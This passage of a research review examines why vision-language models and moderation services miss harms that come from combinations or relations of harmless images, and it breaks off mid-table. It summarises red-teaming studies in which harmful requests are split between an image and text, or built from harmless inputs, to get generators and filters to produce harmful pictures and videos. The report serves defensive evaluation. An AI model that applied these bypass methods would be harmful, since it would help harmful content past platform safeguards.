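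These errors occur early on the way to the verdict, which is one of the three places where a relational harm can get lost. Information about the crack in the helmet mostly failed to reach the part of the computation that produces the verdict, rather than being weighed against the rest of the scene and dismissed.

A likely reason is that the models attend too little to the hazard. In the layers where information moves from the image to the text, the text tokens attended less to the edited region in the missed cases than in the correctly judged ones. Two of the three models also attended little to the same region in the safe image, so the scene and the request seem to determine where attention goes, whether or not there is a hazard.

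*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) describes a similar gap in a driving model. The researchers could recover evidence of a hazard from the model's internal representation, but that evidence influenced the planned speed much less than the car's own recent motion did.

### Strengthening the weak step

If the signal fades between the image and the text, more attention to the right tokens should help. The researchers first increased attention to the edited region, which recovered 19 of the 59 hazards, compared with 10 for random tokens. But this method requires knowing which region to choose, and a working system wouldn't have that information.

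Their full method finds the tokens automatically. For each visual token, it estimates how far that token alone would push the following text towards "unsafe". It then multiplies the attention weights for the top 10% of tokens by 32 before normalising them. The method requires no further training and no change to the prompt. The researchers chose the settings on half of the image pairs and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves.

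| Change to the model | Pairs right, of 180 | Seen hazards recovered, of 59 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | – |
| More attention to the selected tokens | 93 | 32 |
| More attention to random tokens | 74 | 14 |
| More attention to all visual tokens | 77 | 12 |
| Lower threshold for "unsafe" | 78 | 18 |
| Final token pushed towards "unsafe" | 66 | 14 |

The attention method also flagged 15 of the 142 safe images that had previously passed, while lowering the threshold flagged 12. This comparison is a little unfair because the researchers used one threshold for all three models, even though Gemma-3's scores vary over a much wider range. But moving a threshold can't change how well a model ranks unsafe images above safe ones, and the attention method improved that ranking in every model.

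Timing also supports the diagnosis. When the researchers applied the same increase in attention to the same tokens in later layers, after information from the image had passed into the text, they recovered only one of the 59 hazards.

These results also count against a general shift towards "safe" as the whole explanation. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) reports that adding an image to a harmful instruction shifts a model's internal state in this way, whatever the true label. If that were the whole problem, a general correction should fix it, but the two general corrections in the table recovered fewer than a third of the hazards. Gemma-3 also erred in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging 22 of the 60 safe images.

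Even with the attention method, the models got only 52% of the pairs right.

### The check on MSSBench

The researchers applied the same method to the 600 chat pairs in MSSBench without adjusting it. The number of pairs with both verdicts correct rose from 107 to 137 for Qwen2.5-VL, from 72 to 187 for InternVL3 and from 191 to 290 for Gemma-3. False alarms also rose, most of all in Gemma-3, where they went from 60 to 95 of the 600 safe images. The final token became dominant at nearly the same layer as on SSU-Bench.

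Image size partly predicts the safety label of MSSBench's chat images, a flaw that could affect models' scores. The safe images are photographs from COCO, a standard research collection, while the unsafe ones come from a web search and tend to be larger. *What Does a Safety Label Measure?* reports that a rule that calls an image unsafe if its longer side exceeds 640 pixels is right 82.3% of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.2% on the same images. Of seven commercial models, only Claude Opus 5.5 clearly beat the rule, with 88.4%, and it scored 92.0% on 88 pairs with images of matching size.

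Image size probably doesn't explain the attention method's results. In the audit, padding every image to the same size hardly changed the results for the two small models that ranked the images best. But the two photographs in an MSSBench pair differ in many ways besides the hazard. The MSSBench check therefore shows that the method works on other images, but the evidence about where hazards get lost still comes from SSU-Bench.

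The audit also shows that an ordinary threshold on the risk score could fix part of the problem. Qwen3.5-2B gave the unsafe scene the higher risk score in 88.0% of the MSSBench chat pairs, but its labels for single images were only 69.8% accurate. The best possible threshold would have raised that accuracy to 79.0%. A moderation team with labelled examples could try this first, since it otherwise requires only the model's scores.

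### Hazards that are too small to see

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety*, argue that models miss many hazards because they don't process images in enough detail. They generated 1,200 images of laboratories, homes, workplaces and potential violence, in which each hazard is small, blurred or partly hidden. In one, a bottle has a smudged nitric acid label, and the user asks whether its contents can be used like water to rinse glassware.

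They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom in by writing the coordinates of a box and receiving an enlarged crop. The reward was

R = 0.3E + 0.1F + 0.6S,

where E is 1 if the crop matches the description of the hazard, F is 1 if the model also used the tool in the correct format, and S is 1 if the answer names the hazard and explains the danger. The percentages below are the share of answers that named and explained the hazard.

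| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Chemical | Home | Industrial | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.1% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 30.0% |
| With the zoom tool, untrained | 60.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 37.5% |
| With a prompt to reflect and correct | 88.2% | 90.3% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| Trained to zoom | 91.4% | 93.0% | 86.7% | 92.5% |

The gain from training is large, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from seeing more detail. The zoom tool alone helped by only 3 to 15 points, although an untrained model may zoom in on the wrong places. Removing the reward for explaining the danger lowered the score most, as expected, since the test measures almost the same thing. The version that reflected on its answer did nearly as well without zooming, but its prompt included a list of the hazards, so its score shows how well the model can explain hazards already listed for it.

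Xu and colleagues didn't check separately whether the ordinary model could read the label, so their results don't show how often it missed a hazard because it failed to read the label and how often because it misjudged the hazard. They also scored the model only on recognising hazards, not on avoiding false alarms.

Size doesn't explain the misses on SSU-Bench. The hazards that models saw but judged safe covered a median of about 4 to 5% of the image, compared with 2 to 4% for hazards in correctly judged pairs. However, Xu and colleagues designed the hazards in their benchmark to be hard to see, while most of those in SSU-Bench are visible enough for the models to answer a question about them.

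Neither set shows how often each cause occurs in ordinary images. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026), a test on household scenes, suggests that the frequency depends on the hazard. In the mildest cases, GPT-5.1 failed to mention the key object 48.0% of the time and Qwen3-VL-30B 65.5%. Qwen3-VL-30B made reasoning errors more often in the potentially fatal cases, where the danger was easier to see.

A team could find out whether its classifier fails to see the decisive detail or sees it but misjudges it by asking about that detail in a sample of hazardous images it labeled safe. Zooming in is worth trying where the answers are wrong. For the other images, it would help only by directing attention to the detail, which a specific question might do with less computation.

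### What the results cover

SSU-Bench is small because matched pairs take a long time to build. Tracing a verdict requires access to a model's internal vectors, and the attention method requires control over its attention weights. A platform that buys moderation from a commercial service has neither.

Outside researchers can still edit a closed model's input. *Same Clip, Different Moment* (2026) edited real videos to remove the road user who was about to cause an accident, which suppressed 49 to 77% of the warnings that six frontier models gave before impact. Some of the remaining warnings came from failed edits or other visible dangers, but some models also kept warning when people saw no reason to. The drop in warnings shows that the hazard influenced many of them, but it doesn't show where in a model the signal weakened when the model missed a hazard.

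The models in SSU-Bench had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. This setup is closer to a fast moderation filter than to a model that can describe the image before deciding. Zhou and colleagues found that some open models mentioned a safety clue when asked for a caption but ignored it when asked only to judge the image. Having the model write a description first may therefore help it catch some of the missed hazards, although in the simulator tasks this lowered accuracy because the captions contained too much irrelevant detail.

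The larger gap is that none of the image pairs reverses who is doing what to whom. Each edit adds, replaces or alters something, such as turning the light red, putting a fork in the toaster or putting a dog in the boot of a car, so a complete list of objects and their states would distinguish every safe image from its unsafe version. The finding that models usually see the hazards they judge safe therefore applies to details of this kind. The best evidence that the same can happen with relations comes from Zhou's building-site images and from ROLECUE, where some models identified the agent in the image and in the sentence but failed to match the two.

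The attention method might not work for relations either. It scores each visual token by how far that token alone pushes the text towards "unsafe". In the two dinner pictures, the wine would probably get a high score whether the adult or the child was holding it, unless its vector already encoded who was holding it. Increasing attention to the wine could then make the model flag both pictures.

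## Harm spread across several harmless images

Each hazard in SSU-Bench is visible in a single picture, but a post with several pictures can imply something that none of them shows. One photograph might show a ladder under an open window, the next an empty jewellery box and the third a full rucksack on a car seat. Each is harmless on its own, but together they suggest a burglary.

*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, a July 2026 study, tested how well commercial moderation services, guard models and general VLMs detect this kind of combination harm. The commercial services missed most of it, but they weren't built for this task.

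### The image sets

The dataset has 1,434 harmful sets of images and as many harmless ones. The harmful sets cover seven categories: violence, gore, sexual content, self-harm, financial crime, hate and extremism, and regulated goods such as drugs and weapons. The researchers used 574 sets for testing, half of them harmful.

Most of the harmful sets consist of generated pictures. A language model produced topics, expanded each into a harmful scene and split the scene into descriptions of separate pictures. Each picture had to be harmless on its own, with the clues spread across the set. Each topic also had to allow for a closely matched harmless scene.

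After automated checks, two of four annotators independently reviewed each set. They looked at each picture separately before judging the whole set. For harmful sets, they chose a category and wrote a short reason based on what was visible. They discussed disagreements with the researchers, who revised or removed any set that remained ambiguous.

These checks make it hard for a classifier to succeed by finding a gun or a wound in one picture, but they don't force it to work out how the pictures relate. A list of everything in the burglary pictures would be enough to raise suspicion, and the published examples suggest that this is true of many sets. One harmful set shows a butcher's counter and mannequins, while a harmless one shows a meat market and anatomical models.

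Some of the labels are also debatable, because the instructions allowed harmless stand-ins for harmful things. One set labelled harmful shows coloured tablets stamped with stars, a plastic bag, a precision scale and a large quantity of coloured pieces, which together are meant to suggest drug dealing. The study's own detector identified the tablets as sweets and passed the set, which counted as an error. If the pictures do show sweets, the detector described them correctly. On a real platform, a caption or the account's other posts might show whether the set is about drug dealing.

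### What the services and models caught

The researchers tested the VLMs and the guard model Llama Guard 4 on each set of pictures twice, first as separate images and then as a collage. The four commercial services received only the collage.

| System | Harmful sets flagged, separate pictures | Harmful sets flagged, collage | Harmless sets passed, collage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 5.6% | 9.4% | 98.6% |
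| Alibaba | – | 10.5% | 95.1% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | – | 16.4% | 96.5% |
| Baidu | – | 22.0% | 96.5% |
| Tencent | – | 30.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.6% | 58.5% | 89.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.1% | 64.1% | 90.9% |

Tencent had the highest recall of the four services, but it also flagged 16.7% of the harmless sets. The gap between recall and the false-positive rate was largest for Baidu, at 18 percentage points, followed by Tencent and OpenAI's service at 13 each and Alibaba at 6.

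When Claude Opus 4.6 received separate pictures, it caught nearly all the harmful sets but wrongly flagged 32.7% of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of about 81%. GPT-5.4 sometimes made the same kind of error. In one harmless set, it interpreted tickets or collectibles, cash and handwritten records as an illicit transaction, although they were consistent with hobbyists trading.

With the collage, Claude's recall fell by 30 points and its false-positive rate by 24, so its accuracy dropped only to 77.5%. The collage seems to have made Claude much less likely to flag anything, but only slightly worse at distinguishing harmful sets from harmless ones.

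### Whether the comparison is fair to the services

The Alibaba Cloud service in the study accepts one image per request, and Tencent Cloud's *Single Image Moderation* also handles one image file at a time. If a platform sent the burglary pictures one by one, even a service that worked perfectly would pass all three. The collage at least let the services process the pictures together, although they may never have been trained on such images.

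The format explains only part of the difference between the services and the general models. When GPT-5.4 received separate pictures, its recall was 59 points higher than that of OpenAI's moderation service. When both received the collage, the difference was still 42 points.

Collages can also hide detail. *RealBench* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on real posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, with an average of 7.4 images each. Merging the images lowered GPT-4o's average score from 40.7 to 35.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 35.5 to 27.9. GPT-4o's score fell most on tasks that required reading text in the images, but rose slightly on matching images to sentences. This pattern suggests small details became harder to read, although Zhao and colleagues instead suggest that closed models had little training on composite images.

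Several open models in *RealBench* did better with merged images. InternVL-2.0-26B's score, for example, rose from 9.3 to 25.4. Open models also did well on the harmful collages, where InternVL3-8B was 76.7% accurate, compared with 74.2% for GPT-5.4.

The services' categories also don't match the test. According to OpenAI, its moderation service supports the hate and illicit-activity categories only for text and scores them 0 when it receives an image alone. Of the 1,434 harmful sets, 689 (48%) concern hate, regulated goods or financial crime, though the service could still flag some of these as violence.

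Alibaba Cloud lists many labels for directly visible things, such as guns, knives and drugs, but none for self-harm. It describes its drinking label only as "drinking-related content", without mentioning who is drinking or what, so both dinner pictures could receive it. Baidu AI Cloud's *Photo Review Service* likewise lists broad types of content, including pornography, violence, terrorism and advertising.

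The services also differ from the general models in age and in the instructions customers can give them. According to *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model*, OpenAI built its service on GPT-4o, which is several generations older than GPT-5.4. A customer can tell a general VLM to look for a connection between the pictures, whereas a request to Alibaba's image service contains an image and some settings but no such instruction.

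The study didn't test a more suitable Alibaba product, the *Multimodal Content Moderation Service*, which assesses a post's title, text, comments and up to 30 images together. The study's 10.5% measures how Alibaba's single-image service handles a collage, so a platform that used the multimodal service might get a quite different result. The multimodal service doesn't return results immediately, and Alibaba Cloud recommends waiting 30 seconds before first checking for them.

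### Combining pictures without mixing them up

To detect the burglary, a model has to combine information from several pictures while keeping track of what each one shows. Older open models had trouble with both.

In *More Images, More Problems?*, Das, Bulat and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-OneVision, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2 to count objects in groups of photographs. In one test they kept the number of photographs at seven and the total number of objects the same, but spread the objects over two, three or four of the photographs. Accuracy fell as the objects were spread over more photographs.

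Some of the errors came from the length of the input. When Das and colleagues averaged neighbouring image tokens to make the sequence four to eight times shorter, the models counted better. Blurring the photographs without shortening the sequence didn't improve counting, so the gain didn't come from removing detail. This suggests that a long post could be harder to moderate than a short one, even if the additional pictures are irrelevant.

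Binding errors can also occur across images, when a model assigns an object to the wrong picture. In *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe a model that was asked about one image and chose an answer that combined objects from two. If a post contained one photograph of a child at a table and another of a glass of wine, a model with this problem might report a child with wine.

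Park and colleagues reduced the problem by covering all but one image with random noise. They repeated this for each relevant image and used the resulting scores to choose an answer. The method improved results on several benchmarks without further training. It may be less useful when images are harmful only in combination, because covering the others hides the connection between them.

A model could raise a false alarm about a harmless set of images because of this kind of mix-up, or because it read too much into pictures it identified correctly. GPT-5.4's error about the hobbyists looks like the second case. Asking the model what each picture shows, as SSU-Bench does for single hazards, would help distinguish the two.

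### MiShield and its linking step

The researchers also trained their own detector, MiShield, to write out its reasoning before labelling a set of pictures. It lists the relevant entities, links them across the pictures and works out what the links imply for safety. For the burglary pictures, it would list the ladder, the open window, the empty box and the rucksack, connect them as stages of a theft, and assess the theft against the policy.

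MiShield has only about 8 billion parameters, but its accuracy on the 574 test sets was 91.1%, about 10 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. It still flagged some harmless sets and missed some harmful ones. In one harmless set, it mistook a green object with a grid-like surface, packed in a crate of straw, for a landmine.

To find out which parts of the reasoning mattered, the researchers trained versions without some of the steps. Removing the linking step lowered accuracy by about one point, or about six of the 574 sets. They interpret the drop as evidence that a detector should model relations between images explicitly, but chance could easily account for it. Even if the two versions disagreed on only 5% of the sets, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.9 points.

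The small drop has at least two possible explanations. MiShield may link the pictures internally even when it doesn't write the links down. Or the named entities may be enough to classify most of the sets, so the model rarely needs to link the pictures. Giving a language model only a list of the objects in each picture would help decide between the two. If it scored close to 91%, the dataset would mainly be testing whether models recognise suspicious collections of objects.

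MiShield also had an advantage over the other models because its training and test sets came from the same source, so it could have learned how the generator hides a drug deal or a theft. To check how far its ability transfers, the researchers left some harm categories out of training and tested it on those. MiShield was 86.7% accurate, compared with 84.7% for GPT-5.4, which had no special training on this data.

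That is a fairly good result for a small model, and it suggests MiShield did more than memorise themes. But the unfamiliar categories came from the same dataset, so the result doesn't show how well the model would handle photographs that people took and posted themselves. MiShield's accuracy fell to 83.5% on collages, where it caught 70.0% of the harmful sets and passed 96.9% of the harmless ones.

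In a further check on 200 test sets, human annotators agreed with 88.0% of MiShield's labels and judged 84.5% of its explanations reasonable. The annotators could see MiShield's answers when they made these judgments, which may have made them more likely to agree.

### Generated sets and real posts

Every picture in a generated set is meant to contribute a clue. A real post may include a dozen holiday photographs but only two that matter, and a person who splits harmful content on purpose may choose less obvious clues than a language model does. The study therefore can't show how much of this harm a platform would miss in practice. It also can't show how many false alarms a platform would get, because it used equal numbers of harmful and harmless sets.

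Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, instead labelled 4,000 real posts from the social network Bluesky, each with text and sometimes several images. Llama Guard 4 did badly on these too. On 1,000 random posts, with Bluesky's full policy in the prompt, its F1 was 0.24, compared with 0.44 for the general model from which Meta developed it. With its built-in categories, Llama Guard 4's F1 was 0.14. These scores are imprecise because only about 27 of the random posts were harmful.

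Llama Guard's weakness therefore isn't limited to harm spread across pictures. Still, with its own categories it caught 53% of the harmful posts in a sample that Bluesky had already flagged, compared with 5.6% of the harmful image sets. Some of that difference may come from the text and explicit images in the Bluesky posts, which the image sets don't contain.

Majumdar and colleagues judged each post as a whole, so their labels don't show how many posts were harmful only because of how their pictures combined. Counting those posts would require separate ratings of the parts and the whole, as in VLSU.

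## Deliberate assembly of harmful content from harmless parts

Someone who wants to spread harmful content can deliberately build it from harmless pieces, so that a check on any single piece finds nothing wrong. They might give the pieces to a generator that merges them into a harmful picture or video, use them to disguise a request that an assistant would otherwise refuse, or post them on a platform whose classifier judges each one alone. In tests, generators often produce the harmful result by combining the pieces correctly, so these failures are weak evidence of binding errors. Binding errors also don't explain one documented case from real platforms, which involves hidden hate symbols.

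### Generators that merge harmless images

In *UniSAFE*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested models that can both interpret and generate images. They wrote 781 descriptions of unsafe images and turned each into four requests: a text prompt, an edit to one image, a merger of two images, and an image built up over four turns. All four requests have the same intended result, so differences in the rates of unsafe output show how much the form of the request matters. Three AI models judged the outputs, and their average ratings correlated at 0.96 with people's ratings on a sample.

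Five of the models could merge images. The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful picture.

| Model | Text prompt | Edit to one image | Merger of two images | Four turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26.4% | 29.0% | 34.8% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 44.0% | 51.6% | 43.5% | 53.9% |
| Nexus-GEN | 42.6% | 40.2% | 28.2% | 19.4% |
| OmniGen2 | 55.8% | 44.9% | 26.1% | 17.4% |
| UniWorld-V1 | 59.6% | 45.5% | 28.5% | 36.0% |

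Lee and colleagues conclude that merging images is especially risky, but their figures support this only for GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 did about as badly with a text prompt, and the three open models produced harmful pictures much less often when merging images.

The open models' lower rates may not be a sign of safety. According to Lee and colleagues, open models generate an image whether or not the request is safe, so a harmless result may only mean that the model failed to produce what was requested.

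Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, using 51 pairs of harmless things, such as a syringe and white powder, that suggest something harmful together. Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model, avoided the harmful combination in 58.5% of its pictures, but only 48.6% of all its pictures included both things. Of the pictures that did, only 14.7% were harmless. FLUX.1, a stronger model, included both things in 99.4% of its pictures, and fewer than 1% of those were harmless.

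The newer GPT-image-2 produced the harmful combination in 84% of cases when the request was in text and 67% when it had to merge two images. GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern in *UniSAFE*. The text prompts probably explain the difference. Those in *UniSAFE* describe the whole unsafe scene, which a filter can catch, while those Zhang and colleagues used name two harmless things.

These rates depend on how the researchers defined harm. For example, they count the pair of a child and an arcade as underage gambling, although many pictures of children in arcades are innocent. Their harmless test prompts used other combinations, so the classifier that scored the pictures could have learned to treat certain pairs as harmful regardless of how the two things were related.

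Whatever the exact rates, a generator that produces the harmful picture has combined its parts correctly, so better binding would make such pictures more likely. The missing safeguard is a check on what the finished picture means.

### Requests split between a picture and text

Lee and colleagues also wrote 1,226 descriptions of harmful text and tested whether assistants would produce it. One version of each request was plain text, and another split the request between an image and a text prompt. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 6.2% of the plain requests and 12.7% of the split ones. Gemini 2.5's rates were almost equal, at 36.4% and 36.0%. All 11 open models tested on both versions gave harmful answers less often when the request was split.

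Splitting a request therefore helped only against GPT-5, the model with the best refusals. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5, so the figures don't show whether current assistants have this weakness. An assistant that answers a split request harmfully has combined the two parts, at least well enough to work out what the user wants.

GPT-5 was much more likely to produce a harmful picture than harmful text. Most refusals to write harmful text came from the model itself, while all refusals to make pictures came from a separate block on the request. A separate filter may be worse at interpreting several inputs together, though Lee and colleagues didn't test this.

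### Harmless inputs to video generators

*Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extended the tests to models that generate video with sound. Its benchmark has 11,024 harmful requests, covering every combination of two or more input types from text, images, audio and video. In 2,350 requests every input is harmful alone, and in 7,224 only some are. The other 1,450 are cases of combination harm, in which every input is harmless alone.

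Three experts judged each of the 32,592 resulting videos and counted it as harmful only if it showed the harm that the request was meant to produce. For the requests made entirely of harmless inputs, the success rates were:

| Harmless inputs | Requests | LTX-2 | MiniMax-H3 | daVinci-MagiHuman | Seedance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1,200 | 85.7% | 61.9% | 67.0% | 24.3% |
| Three | 200 | 77.5% | 66.0% | 76.0% | 44.5% |
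| Four | 50 | 60.0% | 70.0% | – | 74.0% |

Seedance 2.0 is a commercial service with its own safeguards, and it refused about a third of the benchmark's requests. The other three are open models.

Seedance appears to make harmful videos much more often as the number of inputs rises, but text may explain much of the increase. Across the whole benchmark, Seedance made harmful videos for 36 to 66% of requests in each combination with text and 6 to 21% in each combination without it. Half of the two-input combinations have no text, while every four-input request includes it.

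Using only harmless inputs gave no clear advantage. Seedance's average, weighted by the number of requests, was about 29% for requests with only harmless inputs and 31% for requests that stated their aim openly. The two groups cover different scenarios, so a small advantage could still exist. Like much other research on bypassing safeguards, the benchmark also includes disguised requests, which often got through.

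*Multi2AV-Safety* also shows that the finished videos are hard to check automatically. A majority vote of three AI judges labelled 49% of the videos harmful, while the experts labelled 76% harmful. Among other things, the AI judges missed harm that sound and picture conveyed together. The experts had a description of the intended scene, which probably helped them recognise some of these cases.

### PerceptGuard's comparison of a whole with its parts

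A platform or developer can also check the inputs before generating anything. Jiang and colleagues trained a detector, PerceptGuard, that gives each request a risk score between 0 and 1. During training, it also scores each input separately, and three loss terms penalise inconsistencies between the request's score and those of its inputs.

One term applies when harmless parts make a harmful whole. If *w* is the score of the whole and *p* is the highest score of any part, the loss is

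max(0, 0.2 + *p* − *w*).

The whole must score at least 0.2 above its riskiest part. If the riskiest part scores 0.3 and the whole scores 0.4, the loss is 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1. Training holds the parts' scores fixed, so it can reduce the loss only by raising the score of the whole.

Another term discourages the detector from giving the whole a low score because a harmful part appears with harmless ones. If exactly one part is harmful and scores *h*, the loss is max(0, *h* − *w* − 0.05), so the whole's score, *w*, can be up to 0.05 below *h* without a penalty. The remaining term, max(0, *w* − *p* − 0.05), applies when both the parts and the whole are harmless. It discourages the detector from raising the score every time parts are combined.

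A harmful request can meet the margin and still go undetected. In the example, raising the whole request's score to 0.5 would reduce the margin loss to zero, but PerceptGuard flags only scores above 0.5, so the request would still pass. Jiang and colleagues therefore also train the detector with an ordinary classification loss, which pushes the scores of harmful requests towards 1 regardless of their parts' scores.

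The researchers added the kinds of training one at a time to find out what each contributed. The last column covers 725 of the requests made up of harmless inputs. In these requests, each input shows a fragment of a harmful event.

| Detector | Recall on all requests | Recall on events split into harmless fragments |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-Omni, an earlier guard model | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| PerceptGuard, safety labels only | 71.4% | 82.5% |
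| With the three loss terms | 76.2% | 87.3% |
| With written explanations added | 82.2% | 90.3% |
| With labels for the type of attack added | 86.1% | 91.7% |

The three loss terms raised recall on the split events by about 5 points. But PerceptGuard was already 30 points ahead of GuardReasoner-Omni with labels alone, so most of its advantage there came from something other than the loss terms, probably the training data.

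Adding harmless inputs to a harmful one can make it harder to detect, but PerceptGuard seems to reduce this problem. Jiang and colleagues took 100 harmful inputs and added one, two and then three harmless ones to each. GuardReasoner-Omni's recall fell from 73% to 56%, while PerceptGuard's was 76% with one harmless input and 79% with three.

PerceptGuard also raised fewer false alarms, flagging 8.5% of 550 harmless requests, compared with 24.0% for GuardReasoner-Omni. Jiang and colleagues made these requests by removing the harmful inputs from harmful requests, so most were probably easy to recognize as harmless. On 428 harder image-text pairs, in which a part may look alarming but the whole is harmless, PerceptGuard flagged 42.5%, still the lowest rate among the six models tested.

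The loss terms may also have made the detector more likely to flag content in general. When PerceptGuard classified a set of chatbot replies, adding the terms cut missed harmful replies from 1,335 to 719 but raised false alarms from 3,132 to 4,404.

Among the training examples whose text and image were separately labelled harmless, 2,135 were harmful together and only 3 were harmless together. A detector could learn from this that any such pair is harmful. PerceptGuard evidently didn't learn this rule, because it flagged only 4 of 75 harmless image-text requests, but training on more harmless pairs might improve its results on the harder ones.

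PerceptGuard's loss can't be applied directly to the two dinner pictures because it needs parts that are separate inputs, and a photograph of a child drinking wine is a single input. A similar loss for relational harm would have to compare two pictures and require the one in which the child drinks the wine to score higher than the one in which the adult does.

### Making a model forget one relation

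A developer could try to remove a harmful relation from the model itself instead of checking requests. Anilkumar and colleagues propose this for triples such as child–drinking–wine. They fine-tune a small set of added weights with a loss that lowers the match between pictures and captions of the unwanted triple, including reworded captions. The loss also preserves the match for the triple's individual parts, related harmless relations and unrelated scenes.

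The researchers tested the method by making CLIP unlearn "kid eating a hamburger", not child–drinking–wine. They chose a harmless relation so that any change would come from their method and not from CLIP's original training. The cosine similarity between picture and caption fell from 0.30 to −0.39 for a reworded caption, from 0.25 to −0.24 for a caption with a new setting, and from 0.27 to −0.43 for a picture in an unfamiliar style. In four checks on content the model was supposed to retain, the similarity changed by only 0.01 to 0.06.

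The method clearly suppresses the caption, but it may not suppress only the relation. The harmless examples that Anilkumar and colleagues describe include a happy child, a hamburger, people drinking coffee and the Eiffel Tower, none of which is close to the forgotten scene. A stricter test would use an adult eating a hamburger while a child sits beside them. CLIP often fails to match such scenes to the right caption, so the method may have lowered the match for any picture that contains both a child and a hamburger.

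The experiment also involved only one relation and no image generator, so it doesn't show whether a generator would stop producing the scene. There is some reason for caution, because Zhang and colleagues tested several existing methods for erasing concepts from a generator and found that they gave only local protection and could damage its ability to make harmless pictures.

Anilkumar and colleagues suggest that their method could be useful for content moderation, but forgetting could let violations through. A filter that compares pictures with the phrase "a child drinking wine" catches a violation only if the similarity is high. If the model has forgotten that triple, the filter will pass a picture that shows it.

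### True pictures arranged to suggest a false claim

Harmless pictures can also mislead without breaking any rule about what they show. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two real photographs of a flood rescue, one of residents waiting and one of a rescue boat leaving. Shown together without the evacuation that took place in between, they suggest that the rescuers abandoned the residents.

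Hu and colleagues built 544 cases of this kind from 61 videos, using real frames and accurate captions. They asked 12 VLMs to judge a claim that the full video contradicts. The table shows the average share of answers that accepted the false claim.

| What the model received | Six proprietary models | Six open models |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Frames from across the video, in order | 7.6% | 9.0% |
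| Frames from across the video, shuffled | 7.9% | 8.5% |
| Frames selected and arranged to mislead | 61.9% | 68.7% |

Recent models also accepted false claims. GPT-6 Sol accepted 62% of them and Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted 64%. When the models accepted a false claim, their average stated confidence was between 0.72 and 0.95.

Shuffling ordinary frames made almost no difference, so the choice of frames probably matters more than their order. But Hu and colleagues didn't shuffle the misleading selections in this comparison, and order may matter more once someone has removed the frames that would correct the false impression.

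Missing context explains these errors better than faulty binding does. A model can identify everyone in the two rescue photographs but still not know about the evacuation. If the models were mainly misreading the pictures, accurate captions should have prevented most of the errors, but in one test GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 64% of the false claims when it received the mixture of images and captions, compared with 72% when it received only the images. People who saw only the selected frames might draw the same conclusion, but the models were wrong to accept the claim so confidently when the evidence didn't settle it.

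Checking the posts for signs of manipulation helped little. Claude Haiku 5.5 performed close to chance when it inspected posts one at a time. Given the whole sequence, it detected 21% of the 42 misleading feeds and wrongly flagged 10% of the ordinary ones. Having a second model review the first one's answer prevented more errors, but 35 to 77% of the false claims still got through, depending on the models. Finding the original video would be a more reliable check because it would restore what the selection left out.

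All of this took place in simulation, with the researchers playing the part of the people who post the pictures.

### Use outside the laboratory

According to a report on AI misuse cited in *Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), people have made and spread numerous AI-generated pictures with antisemitic and neo-Nazi symbols hidden in ordinary scenes. A viewer may see only a landscape or a street until stepping back or shrinking the picture reveals the symbol. The paper also cites a November 2023 article with examples, published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology.

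These accounts, which this report cites second-hand, are reasonable evidence that people have used the technique, but they don't show how common it is or how many of the pictures got past a platform's classifier. Qu and colleagues made 1,571 such pictures to measure how well classifiers detect them. Q16, the best of six moderation classifiers, flagged 21% of those with hidden words and 25% of those with hidden symbols. None of the nine VLMs they tested detected more than about 10%.

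Some of the classifiers missed many symbols even when they weren't hidden. Google's SafeSearch flagged only 15% of the symbols in plain view and 2% of the hidden ones. Hiding the symbols made a much bigger difference to Q16, which flagged 85% of them in plain view and 25% when hidden.

Qu and colleagues attribute these failures to image encoders that respond to fine detail and overlook the larger pattern. Their most effective image treatment supports this explanation: blurring the picture and then increasing its contrast made the hidden messages considerably easier for models to detect. Binding errors don't explain the failures, because the hidden symbol is a single shape and the viewer doesn't have to work out who is doing what. The picture also isn't really made of harmless parts, since the symbol is hateful by itself once someone sees it.

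Zhang and colleagues suggest that people would choose coded combinations of ordinary things because each part is easy to defend as innocent, but they assume this motive and haven't observed what people do. They also found that generators were especially poor at avoiding pairs that suggest hate or harassment, whose meaning depends on social context. As with the chrysanthemums at the wedding, a classifier could miss the insult simply because it hasn't learned the code.

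To show that people exploit binding errors, a platform would need examples of harmful posts that its classifier passed because it mixed up who was doing what. It could look for them by testing whether the classifier identifies roles correctly in a sample of violating posts that other users reported. But the uploaders may not have known about this weakness. A series of similar posts from the same accounts, changed after each removal, would be better evidence of intent.

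## What the error rates mean for a platform

Benchmarks often contain as many harmful items as harmless ones, but on a platform harmless posts far outnumber harmful ones. A false-positive rate that looks small on a benchmark can therefore produce many more false alarms than correct flags.

### One million posts

Suppose a platform receives a million posts with several pictures each, and 1,000 of them are harmful only in combination. A classifier with recall R and false-positive rate F catches 1,000R of the harmful posts and flags 999,000F of the harmless ones. Its precision is

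1,000R / (1,000R + 999,000F).

The table applies this formula to three systems' rates on the image sets in *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*. OpenAI's service received each set as a collage, while the other two received separate pictures.

| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful posts caught | Harmful posts missed | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
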